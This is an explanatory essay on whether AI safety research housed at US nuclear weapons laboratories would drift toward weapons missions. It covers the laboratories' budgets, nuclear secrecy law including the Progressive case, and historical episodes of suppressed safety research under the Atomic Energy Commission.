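# Would AI safety research at US nuclear weapons laboratories bend toward national-security missions?

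## The laboratories, their sponsors and what it means for research to bend

Lawrence Livermore, Los Alamos and Sandia are the three US national laboratories that design nuclear weapons and maintain existing ones. They belong to the Department of Energy and have some of the largest computers in the world. AI safety research needs large computers and people who can run them, so several proposals would have the department support this research and publish the results. The main objection is that research housed beside a weapons programme might come to serve that programme, and that secrecy rules might keep the findings from the public.

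In a hypothetical case, five university researchers study the inner workings of a language model, the kind of AI system behind a chatbot, and Livermore gives them six months of computer time. Several people could now change the team's work without giving it an order. The official whose programme pays for the machine can ask for results that the programme can use. The laboratory's director can extend the arrangement or let it lapse, a reviewer can hold back a paper, and a manager with too many jobs in the queue can run the team's last. Congress can cut the budget line that funds the arrangement.

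AI safety research is research on making AI systems behave as intended and on finding out when they do not. The five researchers work on interpretability, the part of the field that studies what happens inside a trained model. A language model's behaviour comes from training rather than from rules written by programmers. Training adjusts billions of numbers until the model predicts text well, and nobody can tell how the model will behave just by reading them. Interpretability researchers run text through the model, record its internal signals, look for patterns that go with a concept or a step of reasoning, and alter those patterns to see whether the output changes. This takes access to the model's full set of numbers and, for large models, a lot of computing time. A technique for spotting unreliable answers from a model's internal signals could help the public judge a commercial chatbot,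 and a weapons programme could use the same technique to decide whether to trust a model that searches old warhead records.

### Who runs a laboratory and who pays for it

The government owns Livermore, and a private company runs it under contract. *Science and Technology on a Mission*, a set of slides by a Livermore programme manager (Antoun, 2026), lists the company's members as the University of California and the firms Bechtel, BWXT and Amentum, and puts its staff at about 9,340. Sixteen of the department's 17 laboratories use this government-owned, contractor-operated model. Their researchers therefore work for a contractor and are not civil servants, which puts some distance between them and the officials in Washington.

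The laboratories' funding closes much of that distance because the money goes to separate programmes, each with its own purpose. The Department of Energy's *FY 2027 Congressional Justification Laboratory Tables* (2026) list many separate lines for Livermore, including $188.7 million for one warhead programme, the W87-1, and $498,000 for basic energy sciences. The sponsor of a piece of work is the agency or programme that pays for it and approves its goals.

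The chief sponsor of the three weapons laboratories is the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which the Congressional Research Service (2026) describes as a semiautonomous agency within the Department of Energy. The NNSA maintains the nuclear stockpile and works on nonproliferation and nuclear emergencies. The department's Office of Science is the chief sponsor of the open-science laboratories, such as Argonne and Oak Ridge, and most of their work is unclassified. Hill Heat's *Overview of the Department of Energy’s Fiscal Year 2027 Budget Request* (2026), a briefing paper for a House hearing, lists ten laboratories that fall solely within that office.

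The contrast is clear in the budget. The shares below are calculated from the department's tables. "Enacted" means money Congress has approved, and "request" means money the administration asked for to fund fiscal 2027, which began on October 1, 2026.

| Laboratory | Department money, 2027 request | Weapons share, 2026 enacted | Weapons share, 2027 request | Nonproliferation share, 2027 request | Office of Science share, 2027 request |
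|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lawrence Livermore | $3.20 billion | 86.7% | 88.6% | 8.8% | 1.2% |
| Los Alamos | $6.75 billion | 84.6% | 89.3% | 5.1% | 0.6% |
| Sandia | $3.98 billion | 84.2% | 87.9% | 8.5% | 1.1% |
| Oak Ridge, for comparison | $1.86 billion | 3.5% | 5.5% | 11.4% | 56.6% |

Tri-Valley CAREs, a group that has long monitored and criticised Livermore, puts nuclear weapons activities at roughly 89% of the laboratory's fiscal 2027 request. The budget tables support this figure. The group's further argument, that Livermore's AI work must therefore be mostly weapons work, is weaker because a laboratory-wide share doesn't show what any one project is for. "Weapons activities" is also the name of a budget account, which at Livermore covers site security, building repairs and $578.8 million for fusion experiments as well as warheads.

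The tables also count only the department's own money, but the laboratories do paid work for outside sponsors too, under an arrangement long known as Work for Others. Nuclear Watch New Mexico's *Sandia National Laboratories FY 2027 Congressional Budget Request* (2026), a chart by another critical group, estimates this work at $1.6 billion a year at Sandia. Including it lowers the weapons share there to 62.7%. The group estimates only $225 million for Los Alamos, which leaves weapons at 86%. Livermore may be closer to Sandia. Antoun gives Livermore's annual budget as about $3.7 billion, around $1 billion more than the department's table shows for fiscal 2026. If that whole sum is the right base, weapons activities make up about 62% of it, though Antoun does not break the total down and the estimate is rough.

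Nuclear Watch New Mexico's examples of the outside sponsors that provide the remaining money are the Departments of Defense and Homeland Security, the FBI and the CIA. These are different agencies, but the kind of mission they fund is largely the same, so the remaining money should not be treated as civilian.

Outside researchers who get time on Livermore's large machines are very likely using computers that the weapons programme bought. The fiscal 2027 request includes $233.3 million for simulation and computing in Livermore's weapons account. The Office of Science's line for computing research at Livermore is $9.7 million, up from $3.2 million in fiscal 2026.

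### The money a director may spend

The one sizeable exception to payment by programme is laboratory-directed research and development. Under a provision first enacted in 1990, the director of a weapons laboratory may choose research projects and fund them from part of the laboratory's national-security money. The U.S. Code's *Laboratory-directed Research and Development Programs* requires the Secretary of Energy to set aside between 5 and 7% of that money. A separate provision of the Code, which came out of appropriations law, caps the share at 6%, so in practice the range is 5 to 6%.

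The sums are large by the standards of academic research. Five to six percent of Livermore's requested weapons and nonproliferation money for fiscal 2027 would be roughly $156 million to $187 million, at least four times the Office of Science's total spending there. If an interpretability project at Livermore needed a sponsor that would not ask for a weapons product, this money would be the first place to look.

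But under the statute, the money goes to projects the director selects for "maintaining the vitality of the laboratory in defense-related scientific disciplines." AI would easily count as such a discipline, and the wording leaves room for work with no military product, but it does not recognise public benefit as a reason for choosing a project. A director could lawfully fund interpretability research one year because it draws good computer scientists to Livermore, then stop the next year because another field draws better ones. Another rule in the U.S. Code also ties research money to a purpose. Funds for cleaning up contaminated weapons sites may go to laboratory-directed research only if the research supports the cleanup.

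Livermore already has some interest in AI safety. Antoun lists "model safety and trust" among the laboratory's AI topics, alongside strategic deterrence and drug design, but does not say who funds this work or whom it is meant to serve.

### Four tests

Budget shares describe the pressure on a project, but judging whether the project gave way requires looking at what happened to particular pieces of research. The department's laboratories offer plenty of examples. In the House Committee on Science, Space, and Technology's *From Transformative Science to Technological Breakthroughs* (2025), the record of a hearing on the laboratories, subcommittee chairman Randy Weber credits them with sequencing the first human genome and achieving fusion ignition, among much else. Asking the same things of each case helps to compare work this varied: who set the research questions, who kept money and machine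 time when they ran short, who decided on publication, and what happened to unwelcome findings. The five researchers at Livermore can illustrate all four.

Every sponsor has some say over the questions, so a team doesn't fail the test just because its sponsor approved a broad aim. Suppose the team set out to learn how language models come to conceal their own mistakes. It passes if its members hit a dead end after three months and themselves choose a new approach to the same problem. It fails if the laboratory renews their time on condition that they study a model for sorting warhead inspection reports, and the original problem drops out of the work plan. The evidence to look for is the work plans from before and after the change, and some sign of who wanted it.

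Shortage is the more revealing test, because generous and grudging hosts behave much alike when resources are plentiful. Suppose an urgent warhead calculation needs most of the machine for two months. The team passes if an agreement signed beforehand guarantees it a fixed minimum of computing time or makes up the lost hours later. It fails if its jobs wait until the six months are over. Money can also run short, and then a comparison with other laboratories is essential to tell whether weapons work is the cause. The fiscal 2027 request cuts biological and environmental research at both Livermore and Oak Ridge, so the cut follows the programme rather than the laboratory. Livermore's line falls from $29.4 million to $6.0 million, while the laboratory's total from the Department of Energy rises by 21%. At Oak Ridge, where weapons work is a small part of the whole, the same line falls from $85.0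 million to $20.1 million. Civilian work is still being squeezed across the department as a whole. The department's *FY 2027 Congressional Justification* raises the NNSA's defence money by 29% over fiscal 2026 and lowers energy programmes by 38%.

Some review before publication is unavoidable at a site that holds so many secrets, especially Restricted Data, the legal class of nuclear-weapons information that is secret unless the government declassifies it. The team passes on publication if a reviewer checks its paper for classified information within a set time, identifies the specific sentences that must be removed, and lets the rest appear in a journal. It fails if the sponsor's office holds back a paper that contains nothing classified, calls the method "sensitive", and offers no way to appeal. In a milder failure, which outsiders could easily miss, the researchers learn which topics cause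 delay and stop writing about them.

Another test is what happens to findings the sponsor would rather not have. A team might discover, for example, that a model the laboratory has adopted for its own work gives confident wrong answers whenever a document is more than a few pages long. The arrangement passes if the paper is published, the laboratory changes how it uses the model, and the team's next application is considered in the ordinary way. It fails if the finding goes into an internal file and the next call for proposals leaves out the topic. This is the hardest of the four tests to apply to real cases. Buried findings leave few traces, so a clean public record is weaker evidence of independence than a single known case in which a result awkward for the sponsor was published.

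A project can pass on some of the four and fail on others. For example, the Livermore team could publish everything it writes and still, by the third year, be working on questions that only the weapons programme wanted answered.

### When security work is not bending

Research bends when it changes to serve the sponsor's main mission instead of the purpose for which it was set up. If the NNSA pays Livermore to find out whether a chatbot could help somebody build a nuclear weapon, and the agreement describes the work that way from the start, then a secret report to the NNSA is what both parties agreed to. The research has not bent, though one may still think the work unwise or the secrecy excessive.

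A project that loses its funding does not count as having bent. If the five researchers leave after six months and nobody replaces them, the public has lost some safety research, but none of it has moved to the weapons programme. A project can bend without anyone having bad intentions. If a team leader sees that the weapons account is growing and the science line is not, and writes next year's proposal to match, the project has bent without any pressure from above. Given the budget shares at the three weapons laboratories, this seems more likely than a direct order.

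It is hard to tell whether research has bent when it had both civilian and military purposes from the start, as is common. Even the Office of Science has a mission, stated in the Department of Energy's *FY 2027 Congressional Justification*, both to transform the understanding of nature and to advance the country's energy, economic and national security. A founding document that allows both civilian and military aims cannot show by itself that either has displaced the other. Better evidence is how staff and machine hours were divided between them over the years, and whether anyone still worked on the civilian aims when money was tight.

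## Information born secret: the Atomic Energy Act and the Progressive case

Who decides what a weapons laboratory can publish depends first on the Atomic Energy Act, which Congress passed in 1946 and rewrote in 1954. The Act created Restricted Data, a category of information that is secret because of its subject, even if no official has reviewed or marked it. On the government's reading, a physicist who works out a warhead design at home from textbooks creates Restricted Data as soon as she writes it down. Lawyers call such information "born secret" or "born classified".

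Under ordinary classification, which presidents set up by executive order, information becomes secret only when an authorised official concludes that its release would damage national security. The government must also own or control the information, so a private citizen's own ideas fall outside this system. The government can classify work done at Livermore this way because it pays for the work and owns the site. For laboratory staff, the born-secret doctrine therefore adds to a classification power the government already has.

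### What the law covers

DOE's *Restricted Data* reproduces the current definition, which covers all data on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons; the production of special nuclear material (chiefly plutonium and enriched uranium); and the use of that material to produce energy. The 1946 wording was similar but did not name design separately. The definition excludes only data that the government has declassified or moved out of the category, so new data on these subjects is secret from the start.

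The government's lawyers defended this reading in 1979, in court papers quoted in *'Born Classified'* (Goodale, 1979), a column by a lawyer who was also an executive of the New York Times Company. They argued that Congress wanted time to assess a discovery before it became public. They also pointed out that the 1946 Act had made the production of fissionable material a government monopoly, so a rule covering everybody's data was less strange than it looked. This argument suits the 1946 Act better than its successor, which let private companies build and run reactors under licence.

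*Classification and declassification of Restricted Data* (2019), a section of the US Code, allows declassification if publication would not bring "undue risk to the common defense and security". The statute still gives the decision to the Atomic Energy Commission, but its successor, the Department of Energy, now has that role. If the data mainly concern the military use of weapons, the Department of Defense must also agree, and the President settles any disagreement. The two departments can also move such data into a class called Formerly Restricted Data, which, despite its name, remains secret under the protections for defence information. Since 2013 they have been able to return weapons-design information to the Restricted Data class.

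How much nuclear information the Department of Energy releases depends heavily on who runs it. Between 1993 and 1997 Hazel O'Leary, then Secretary of Energy, released a full list of US nuclear tests, the size of the plutonium stockpile and most of the classified research on inertial confinement fusion, a way of producing fusion by compressing small capsules of fuel. Steven Aftergood, who watched this from close by, concludes in Secrecy News' *Nuclear Secrecy* (2021) that choosing an agency head committed to openness does more than rewording a regulation. Her disclosures could not be undone, but Aftergood concedes that her successors were more like her predecessors than like her, and the practice of disclosure did not last. A research programme that needs to publish for decades therefore has reason to want written terms as well as a sympathetic secretary.

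The criminal penalties apply even to people who have never worked for the government. When the Progressive case began, according to Goodale, a person who disclosed Restricted Data with "reason to believe" that it would injure the United States or help a foreign nation faced up to ten years in prison, or up to life if they intended that result. To see Restricted Data at a laboratory, a person must need it for the job and hold a security clearance, which follows a background investigation. The clearance does not include a right to publish. It also divides research teams, because cleared members cannot show the secret part of the work to uncleared ones.

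### United States v. The Progressive

Howard Morland, a journalist with little training in physics, figured out how a hydrogen bomb works by interviewing weapons scientists and reading encyclopedia articles. According to *The conundrums of atomic secrecy* (Wilson, 2021), one of those articles was by Edward Teller, who had devised the key design idea with the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam in 1951. Morland wrote up the result for The Progressive, a political magazine in Madison, Wisconsin.

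The government learned of the article from the magazine itself, according to the judge's findings in *United States v. Progressive, Inc* (Warren, 1979). On February 27, 1979, the managing editor sent the article to the Department of Energy and asked it to check the technical details. The department's director of classification and its assistant secretary for defence programmes read it and concluded that a significant portion was Restricted Data. On March 1 the department's general counsel telephoned the editors and asked them not to publish. The assistant secretary met them the next day, said he objected only to the secret passages, and offered to help rewrite those passages. On March 7 the magazine's lawyer answered that it would publish unless a court stopped it. The government sued on March 8, and Warren temporarily barred publication the next day.

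At the main hearing, on March 26, he proposed mediation by a panel that would include two weapons scientists and two people from the media, all with security clearances. The mediation did not happen, and he issued a preliminary injunction, an order that holds until a full trial. To his knowledge, it was the first such injunction against a publication in US history.

Warren found that the article contained concepts vital to the hydrogen bomb that he could not find in public sources. He relied partly on a sworn statement by Hans Bethe, a leading physicist on the wartime bomb project, that the public literature did not reveal the design. Warren accepted that nobody could build a hydrogen bomb from a magazine, since it takes a large industry and many skilled people. But he thought the article might help a medium-sized country avoid dead ends, and only five countries had the weapon some 26 years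 after the first American test. He also reasoned that a court could later correct a mistake that silenced a magazine, but nobody could correct one that led to nuclear war.

The obstacle to an injunction was the Pentagon Papers case of 1971, in which the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from printing a secret history of the Vietnam War. Warren distinguished that case on three grounds: the Vietnam study was historical, the government had shown little danger beyond embarrassment, and the Atomic Energy Act specifically authorised an injunction. But he also concluded that the danger would have justified the order under the ordinary test for stopping publication, even without the statute, so his ruling is weaker support for the born-secret doctrine than its fame suggests.

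Some of the scientific argument over the case was secret. On April 3 a Livermore scientist wrote to Bethe, enclosing documents that he thought bore "directly and importantly" on the dispute. The letter remained classified for 22 years, until May 2001, so he could not contribute it to the public debate. Morland (2002), who published the correspondence, explained that the two could exchange such letters only while Bethe was visiting government sites, because Bethe's university had no facility for classified mail.

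The injunction lasted less than six months. On September 16 the Press Connection, a Madison newspaper, printed in full a letter on hydrogen bomb design by Chuck Hansen, a private citizen who researched nuclear weapons. *Wrestling with Leviathan*, an account in The Progressive that November, counts him among the nuclear "hobbyists" who set out to prove that the government's secrets were not secret. The Harvard Crimson's *Government Gives Up Efforts To Suppress H-Bomb Articles* reported that the Justice Department abandoned the case a day after the letter appeared and dropped its restraint on a student newspaper at Berkeley. The Progressive ran Morland's article as its November cover story.

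No appeals court ever considered whether Congress may make a private person's own ideas secret. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Seventh Circuit's published entry for *United States v. Progressive, Inc* (1979), dated October 1, contains only the word "dismissed". Warren had ruled only on a temporary order, and a district judge's opinion does not bind other courts. The statute stayed in force, and Aftergood reports that the government used it as recently as 2001 to classify privately generated information.

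### The dispute over the doctrine

Defenders of the doctrine argue from the harm a weapons design could do. They argue that a design error is worth preserving if it delays a weapons programme by a year, and Warren gave a historical example. In the late 1930s French physicists overlooked part of how a chain reaction multiplies, and no nuclear physicist noticed the mistake for about a year. If the doctrine covered only government documents, a competent outsider could lawfully publish the missing step. The doctrine also gives officials time to review a discovery before it spreads, which they would not have if secrecy began only after they heard of it.

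Goodale, writing three days before the main hearing, attacked the legal basis first. The Act forbids people to "communicate, transmit, or disclose" Restricted Data and does not mention publishing. The Espionage Act has similar language, and in the Pentagon Papers case the trial judge had found that Congress deliberately left publication out of it. Warren held that the words in the Atomic Energy Act do cover publication in a magazine. Goodale's reading has some force, since a court should expect clear words before it allows censorship. But the Act was meant to keep bomb designs from foreign governments, so it would be odd if it banned handing over a design in private but allowed a magazine to publish it.

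His other objection concerns facts that anyone can combine. The government conceded that parts of the article were already public but claimed that the synthesis was new. Goodale replied that every invention combines known facts, so by this argument the government could claim any new idea in the field. He added that if a journalist could write the article, plenty of people in other countries could too. The Hansen letter partly supports him, since it shows that another private researcher could work out the secret. But it is weak evidence, because by September the lawsuit had drawn attention to the subject and the government's own witness had sworn in open court that Morland's text described the essential design. Anyone trying to reconstruct the bomb then knew that Morland's approach worked. The doctrine's defenders seldom consider that enforcing it in public can confirm the accuracy of what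 the government is trying to suppress, as it did here.

The historian Alex Wellerstein, whose *Restricted Data* (2021) is the fullest history of nuclear secrecy, treats it as a system of ideas, habits and organisations that people have contested from the beginning. Reviewers of the book in *Roundtable Review 15-11* (Rindzevičiūtė, Falcone and colleagues, 2023) add that officials have used secrecy to cover up failures as well as to protect weapons; the best-known case is experiments that exposed people to radiation. Wellerstein accepts that many nuclear secrets should stay secret. The Progressive case suggests that the argument for secrecy is strong for the working details of weapons but much weaker for related general science. The Act does not make this distinction, so the officials who decide what to declassify have to make it.

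### The 1985 directive on fundamental research

Scientists do have a policy that supports them, National Security Decision Directive 189 (NSDD-189), which President Reagan signed in September 1985 and the White House published as *National Policy on the Transfer of Scientific, Technical and Engineering Information* (1985). It came out of a long argument over whether open American science was helping the Soviet military. A National Academy of Sciences study had found that universities and open publication contributed little to the leakage of technology.

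The directive applies to federally funded "fundamental research" at colleges, universities and laboratories, meaning basic and applied research whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share. The products of this research are to remain unrestricted "to the maximum extent possible". If national security requires control, the agency must use classification. It must consider whether classification is needed before awarding a grant or contract, and review the work periodically afterwards. An agency may not place vaguer restrictions on unclassified work, such as by labelling it sensitive.

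The directive's protections do not cover Restricted Data. Its ban on other restrictions has an exception for "applicable U.S. Statutes", and the Atomic Energy Act is one. Even without the exception, a president's directive could not override an Act of Congress. Restricted Data is also classified from the start, so it is never the unclassified research that the directive protects. *Continuing debate over science and secrecy*, an early critique in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, found a loophole in the directive and its accompanying memorandum.

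The directive is still policy, according to Mondaq's *Fundamental Research, National Security, And The Quiet Shift Facing Universities*, though worry about China has put pressure on it. The White House's *National Security Science and Technology Strategy*, issued in August 2026, proposes automated security vetting of research proposals and, where appropriate, continuous monitoring of funded projects. But it also promises to roll back over-classification, which it says keeps capable people from contributing to national security work.

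### Review before publication at a weapons laboratory

An author can break the law without meaning to, so scientists at Livermore, Los Alamos and Sandia must submit papers, slides and computer code for review before sending them outside the laboratory. A laboratory employee with training and authority in the subject compares the material with the department's classification guides, which list what is secret by topic. This reviewer applies decisions the department has already made and cannot declassify anything. Doubtful passages go to the laboratory's classification office and, if the guides do not settle the matter, to the department in Washington. Reviewers also check for export-controlled technology and for companies' or sponsors' confidential information, so a paper can be held up even when it contains nothing classified.

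The Act's declassification section sets no deadline for deciding on a particular document. In the Progressive case the department took two days, but it had two senior officials reading a single article about the hydrogen bomb. In routine work, reviewers have reason to be cautious, since letting a secret through gets them into far more trouble than removing a harmless sentence. In an interview with D'Agostino (2021), Wellerstein described their task as impossible, because they must interpret guidelines and mark up documents with absolute perfection. He doubted that all the small deletions together do much to slow the spread of weapons.

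The born-secret doctrine would seldom affect the five interpretability researchers imagined at Livermore. A paper on how a commercial chatbot represents uncertainty contains no data on weapons or nuclear material. If they tested their method on a model that searches warhead records, the paper's examples could well be Restricted Data, and the team might have to publish the method without them. Ordinary classification is the wider risk, because NSDD-189 permits the sponsor to have the work classified at the outset or at a later review. If an official held back an unclassified paper as "sensitive", the researchers could cite the directive in objecting, but it names nobody they could appeal to.

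## Safety research under the nuclear agency: radiation, reactors and warheads, 1947 to 1990

The Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency that ran US nuclear weapons and nuclear power from 1947 to 1975, paid for research on the dangers of its own technology. Unwelcome findings could expose the commission to lawsuits, slow the building of power stations or force weapons out of service. An AI safety team would be in a similar position if it studied models that its host laboratory was already using.

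### Plutonium injections and the fear of lawsuits

During the Second World War, doctors working for the bomb project secretly injected plutonium into hospital patients to learn what risks the project's workers faced. The commission inherited their reports when it opened on January 1, 1947. In December 1946, Hymer Friedell, the project's former deputy medical director, had recommended releasing a report on two of the patients. He argued that it disclosed nothing beyond what the secrecy guide allowed.

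On February 28, a declassification officer at the commission refused to declassify a report that gave locations and autopsy findings but did not mention consent. The officer feared "a devastating lawsuit" and the publicity that would follow, according to *The AEC's Reaction*, a chapter by the Advisory Committee on Human Radiation Experiments, the 14 private citizens whom President Clinton appointed in 1994 to investigate. The head of the commission's medical division sided with the public relations staff in March.

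Within weeks this was general policy. On April 17 Colonel O. G. Haywood wrote to the commission's office at Oak Ridge that it should release no document on human experiments that "might have adverse effect on public opinion or result in legal suits." Staff were to classify such papers "secret". Three of them were already marked "restricted", a lower classification unrelated to Restricted Data. The blog post *U.S. AEC document* (2012) reproduces the whole memo, including two points in the commission's favour. Haywood exempted the use of radioisotopes to treat patients, and he noted that the general manager had prohibited further human experiments outside that exemption.

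Some of the commission's own scientists disagreed with the policy. In July the declassification officer at Argonne, one of its laboratories, reported that the biology and health directors there thought releasing the plutonium reports would not harm the national interest. One of the reports' authors agreed. The commission still refused to release them because the injections had not been meant to treat anyone.

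The general manager, Carroll Wilson, had meanwhile set rules for future experiments, requiring some hope of benefiting the patient and a written record of consent. The commission then applied the same rules to old reports, releasing only those that met them. None of the 17 earlier plutonium injections met the rules, so the commission used a standard written to protect patients as a reason to withhold the cases in which doctors had protected them least.

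The secrecy also kept useful safety data from the public. In 1950 Wright Langham of Los Alamos and doctors at the University of Rochester began writing up the plutonium results. Many workplaces based their safety procedures on the analysis, but the public could not get the report until 1971. The restriction did not come only from officials, since Langham himself had asked for limited circulation.

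This kind of review extended well beyond the plutonium work. The *ACHRE Report*, by the Advisory Committee on Human Radiation Experiments, cites documents showing that public relations and insurance officials read medical papers before release until at least April 1949. In 1948 the insurance branch did not firmly object to a paper on the effects of radiation and metals, though it thought the paper "might arouse some claim consciousness" among former employees.

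The commission did become more open. A presidential order of 1951 limited classification to matters of national security, and in 1955 the commission's medical advisers counted less than 5% of its medical programme as classified. But that year George LeRoy, a medical school dean who advised on bomb-test research, told senators that a considerable amount of information had still not reached doctors. The Advisory Committee found, in its conclusions on secrecy, that officials had also informally asked people in defence medical discussions to keep unclassified information from the press. In its notes, the committee allows for a more charitable reading of the 1947 policy, that some officials may have believed bad publicity would itself endanger national security. But *Fear of suits, bad publicity fueled secrecy* (Deseret News, 1994) points out that officials had said for decades that such secrecy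 served only national security.

The department declassified Haywood's memo in February 1994, almost 47 years after he wrote it. The Advisory Committee's *Executive Summary and Guide to Final Report* counts nearly 4,000 federally sponsored radiation experiments between 1944 and 1974. Most used small amounts of radioactive tracer and are unlikely to have harmed the adults who took part. The committee thought the greatest harm might be the distrust caused by secrecy. It recommended apologies and compensation where officials had hidden information to avoid embarrassment or liability and so denied people the chance to seek redress.

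### Uranium miners

The commission had early evidence of the danger to uranium miners but did not act on it. Uranium ore gives off radon, a gas that decays into radioactive particles, and miners who breathe in these particles may develop lung cancer many years later. In 1948 Merril Eisenbud, an industrial hygienist at the commission's New York office, recommended writing health protections into its contracts with mine operators. The commission had the leverage to demand such terms because it was the main buyer of the ore.

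Two divisions in Washington rejected the idea, saying the law gave the commission no authority over mine safety. The Advisory Committee's *The Uranium Miners* compares this with the treatment of beryllium, another bomb material, where the same legal doubt existed. The New York office enforced exposure limits at every plant that processed beryllium for the commission, and no new cases followed. The committee's explanation is that beryllium made people ill quickly and got into the newspapers, while lung cancer would take more than a decade to appear. When the New York office insisted on controlling radon too, the commission moved uranium buying to Washington. By Eisenbud's account, the office's director and many of its employees then quit.

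The Public Health Service, a separate federal agency, found radon in the mines at ten to a thousand times the limit for factories. Its staff told the commission at a meeting in January 1951 that these levels would probably injure miners and that ventilation would solve the problem. The group decided that setting a definite limit was "unrealistic". To get into privately owned mines, the researchers had promised the owners not to tell the miners what they found. Wilhelm Hueper of the National Cancer Institute reported that in 1952 the commission's head of biology and medicine pressed the institute to have the European lung cancer figures cut from a talk Hueper was due to give in Colorado. Hueper refused to give the talk and kept his job.

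At least several hundred miners died of lung cancer. Sound research had reached the relevant offices by 1951, but the people who could pay for ventilation did not want to. In 1956 Eisenbud was still arguing that the government should raise the price of uranium if it did not cover the cost of ventilation.

### Gofman and Tamplin at Livermore

John Gofman, a physician and chemist, had already received generous support from the commission's laboratories. In the Department of Energy's *Oral Histories*, he recalled studying heart disease, a subject far from the commission's main business, at the Radiation Laboratory in Berkeley. He once needed a second ultracentrifuge, a $16,000 machine for separating blood components. The business manager objected that the budget had no money for it, and Ernest Lawrence, the laboratory's founder, told him to buy it anyway. Gofman later led biomedical research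 at Livermore, funded by the same commission division whose genetics work led to the government's human genome programme.

In October 1969 he and his Livermore colleague Arthur Tamplin told an engineering symposium that the government's radiation guideline was far too lax. The guideline allowed the population an average of 0.17 rads (a unit of absorbed radiation) a year on top of natural and medical exposure. They estimated that if everyone in the country received that dose, at least 16,000 more people would develop cancer or leukaemia each year.

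Rough arithmetic shows where the number comes from. At 0.17 rads a year, a person receives about 5 rads by the age of 30. If each rad raises the cancer rate by 1%, then 5 rads raise it by 5%. Cancer was killing about 320,000 Americans a year, so a 5% increase would mean 16,000 more deaths a year. A risk of 2% per rad would double that to 32,000, which The Nation's *John Gofman's Nuclear Courage* gives as Gofman and Tamplin's worst case. They wanted the limit cut tenfold, to less than 0.017 rads a year.

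Critics could dispute this in two ways. First, they could question the risk per rad. Nobody could observe the effect of such small doses directly, so the estimate rested on people who had received large ones, such as survivors of the atomic bombs, and on the assumption that harm is proportional to dose all the way down to zero. If the body repairs small amounts of damage, the true figure would be lower. Second, they could point out that nobody expected the whole population to receive the full permitted dose. That weakens the 16,000 as a forecast but does little to defend the guideline, since a limit that no power station needs could be lowered with little difficulty.

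In *Response to Gofman and Tamplin*, published in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists in 1970, the commission rejected the claim that its protection standards were inadequate. In 1972 a National Academy of Sciences committee, using the same assumption of proportional harm, calculated that 5 rem over 30 years, practically the same exposure, would cause between 3,000 and 15,000 cancer deaths a year. Its best estimate was 6,000, an increase of about 2%. Gofman and Tamplin's lower figure was just above the top of the committee's range, and their higher figure was about five times its best estimate. The committee did agree with them that the existing guideline was unnecessarily high, reasoning that society could meet its needs with much less exposure.

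By then the two men were in trouble at Livermore. According to The Nation, the commission removed the funding for 12 of Tamplin's 13 staff and later threatened the $250,000 that supported Gofman's cancer research. Gofman asked the National Cancer Institute to replace the money, but it turned him down, and he resigned and went back to Berkeley. The Los Angeles Times' *John Gofman, 88; physicist warned about radiation risks* also reports that the pair lost nearly all their research money and eventually their positions, and that they had published despite strong efforts to censor them.

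Both accounts are sympathetic to Gofman, but the commission's side remembered things differently. John Totter directed the commission's biology and medicine division from 1967 to 1972, and the Department of Energy's notes to its interviews with veterans of the period cite his recollections as conflicting with Gofman's. The notes also mention Gofman's outspoken style. He had called for a five-year halt to new nuclear plants and described licensing one as "licensing random premeditated murder". An agency might stop funding such a person because it disliked his findings, doubted his science or objected to his campaign against its programme, and it is hard to tell from the surviving accounts which motive applied. The staff cut was damaging whatever the motive. Tamplin lost 12 of his 13 assistants, who had made no such accusations, and without them he could not easily have improved the estimate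 that the commission thought was wrong.

### Reactor safety at Oak Ridge

A nuclear reactor keeps producing heat after it shuts down because its used fuel is radioactive. If a large pipe breaks and the cooling water escapes, an emergency system has to flood the core before the fuel melts. By 1971 the Atomic Energy Commission was licensing much larger reactors than before, and small-scale tests at its Idaho site had raised concerns that steam pressure might keep the emergency water from reaching the core. The commission issued interim rules that year and then held public hearings on them.

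Outside critics came mainly from the Union of Concerned Scientists, a Massachusetts group. They went to Oak Ridge and Idaho, where the commission's own researchers studied accidents, expecting to find opponents. Daniel Ford, the group's spokesman, testified that many of the researchers held positions close to the group's and "quite divergent" from the commission's official one. *Challenging the Atomic Energy Commission on Nuclear Reactor Safety* (2019) reproduces the passage. Ford had an obvious interest in telling the hearing that the other side's experts agreed with him, but he said it publicly during the proceedings, when anyone from the laboratories could have contradicted him.

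Milton Shaw, who ran reactor development at the commission, also controlled funding for water-reactor safety research. In *How Milton Shaw blew nuclear safety* (2010), the son of an Oak Ridge chemist writes that his father worked on reactor accidents from 1960 to 1964, saw early signs of pressure from Shaw and moved to another subject. This is a family recollection on an openly partisan blog, so it is weak evidence on its own. If the account is right, a researcher quietly dropped a subject that he expected to cause trouble.

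The hearings ran from January 1972 to July 1973, filled more than 22,000 pages of transcript and did lasting damage to the commission's reputation. In December 1973 the commission announced new emergency cooling requirements, which made small but important changes to the interim rules. By then its new chairman, Dixy Lee Ray, had taken safety research away from Shaw's division.

Alvin Weinberg, who had directed Oak Ridge since 1955, lost his post in 1973. By his own later account, Chet Holifield, a powerful congressman on the committee overseeing the commission, had told him to leave nuclear energy if he was worried about reactor safety. Weinberg had also championed a molten-salt reactor that competed with the type Shaw and Holifield favoured, so safety may not have been the only reason for his removal. Whatever the reasons, other laboratory directors could see that the man most identified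 with reactor safety had gone.

Congress abolished the commission in the Energy Reorganization Act of 1974 to separate reactor regulation from reactor development. From January 1975 a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission licensed civilian reactors and had its own research office, so its safety research no longer depended on the officials who were developing reactors. A second new agency, the Energy Research and Development Administration, took over reactor development, the weapons programme and the laboratories. It became part of the Department of Energy in 1977.

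The law separated regulation from promotion only for civilian nuclear power. The agency that built warheads still judged their safety, jointly with the armed services that used them, and no outside body licensed the weapons.

### Warhead safety at Sandia

Sandia designs most of the parts of a nuclear weapon outside the nuclear explosive, including the electrical system that fires it. In the late 1960s its engineers began to study what they called abnormal environments, such as a burning aircraft. A 1968 government standard required the chance of a nuclear explosion in any such accident to be less than one in a million. The engineers could not show that existing weapons met it. Heat could char the insulating board beneath a circuit until it conducted electricity, and nobody could predict where the current would go.

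Between 1968 and 1972, Sandia's engineers worked out a way to keep an accident from setting off a nuclear explosion. They isolate the firing circuits behind strong switches that operate only on a specific coded signal, and add components that fail early in a fire, so that a burning weapon becomes inoperable before the heat can defeat the switches. Sandia, with Los Alamos, also recommended a less sensitive chemical explosive that is very unlikely to detonate in a fire or crash. This reduces the separate danger that the chemical explosive will scatter plutonium without a nuclear explosion.

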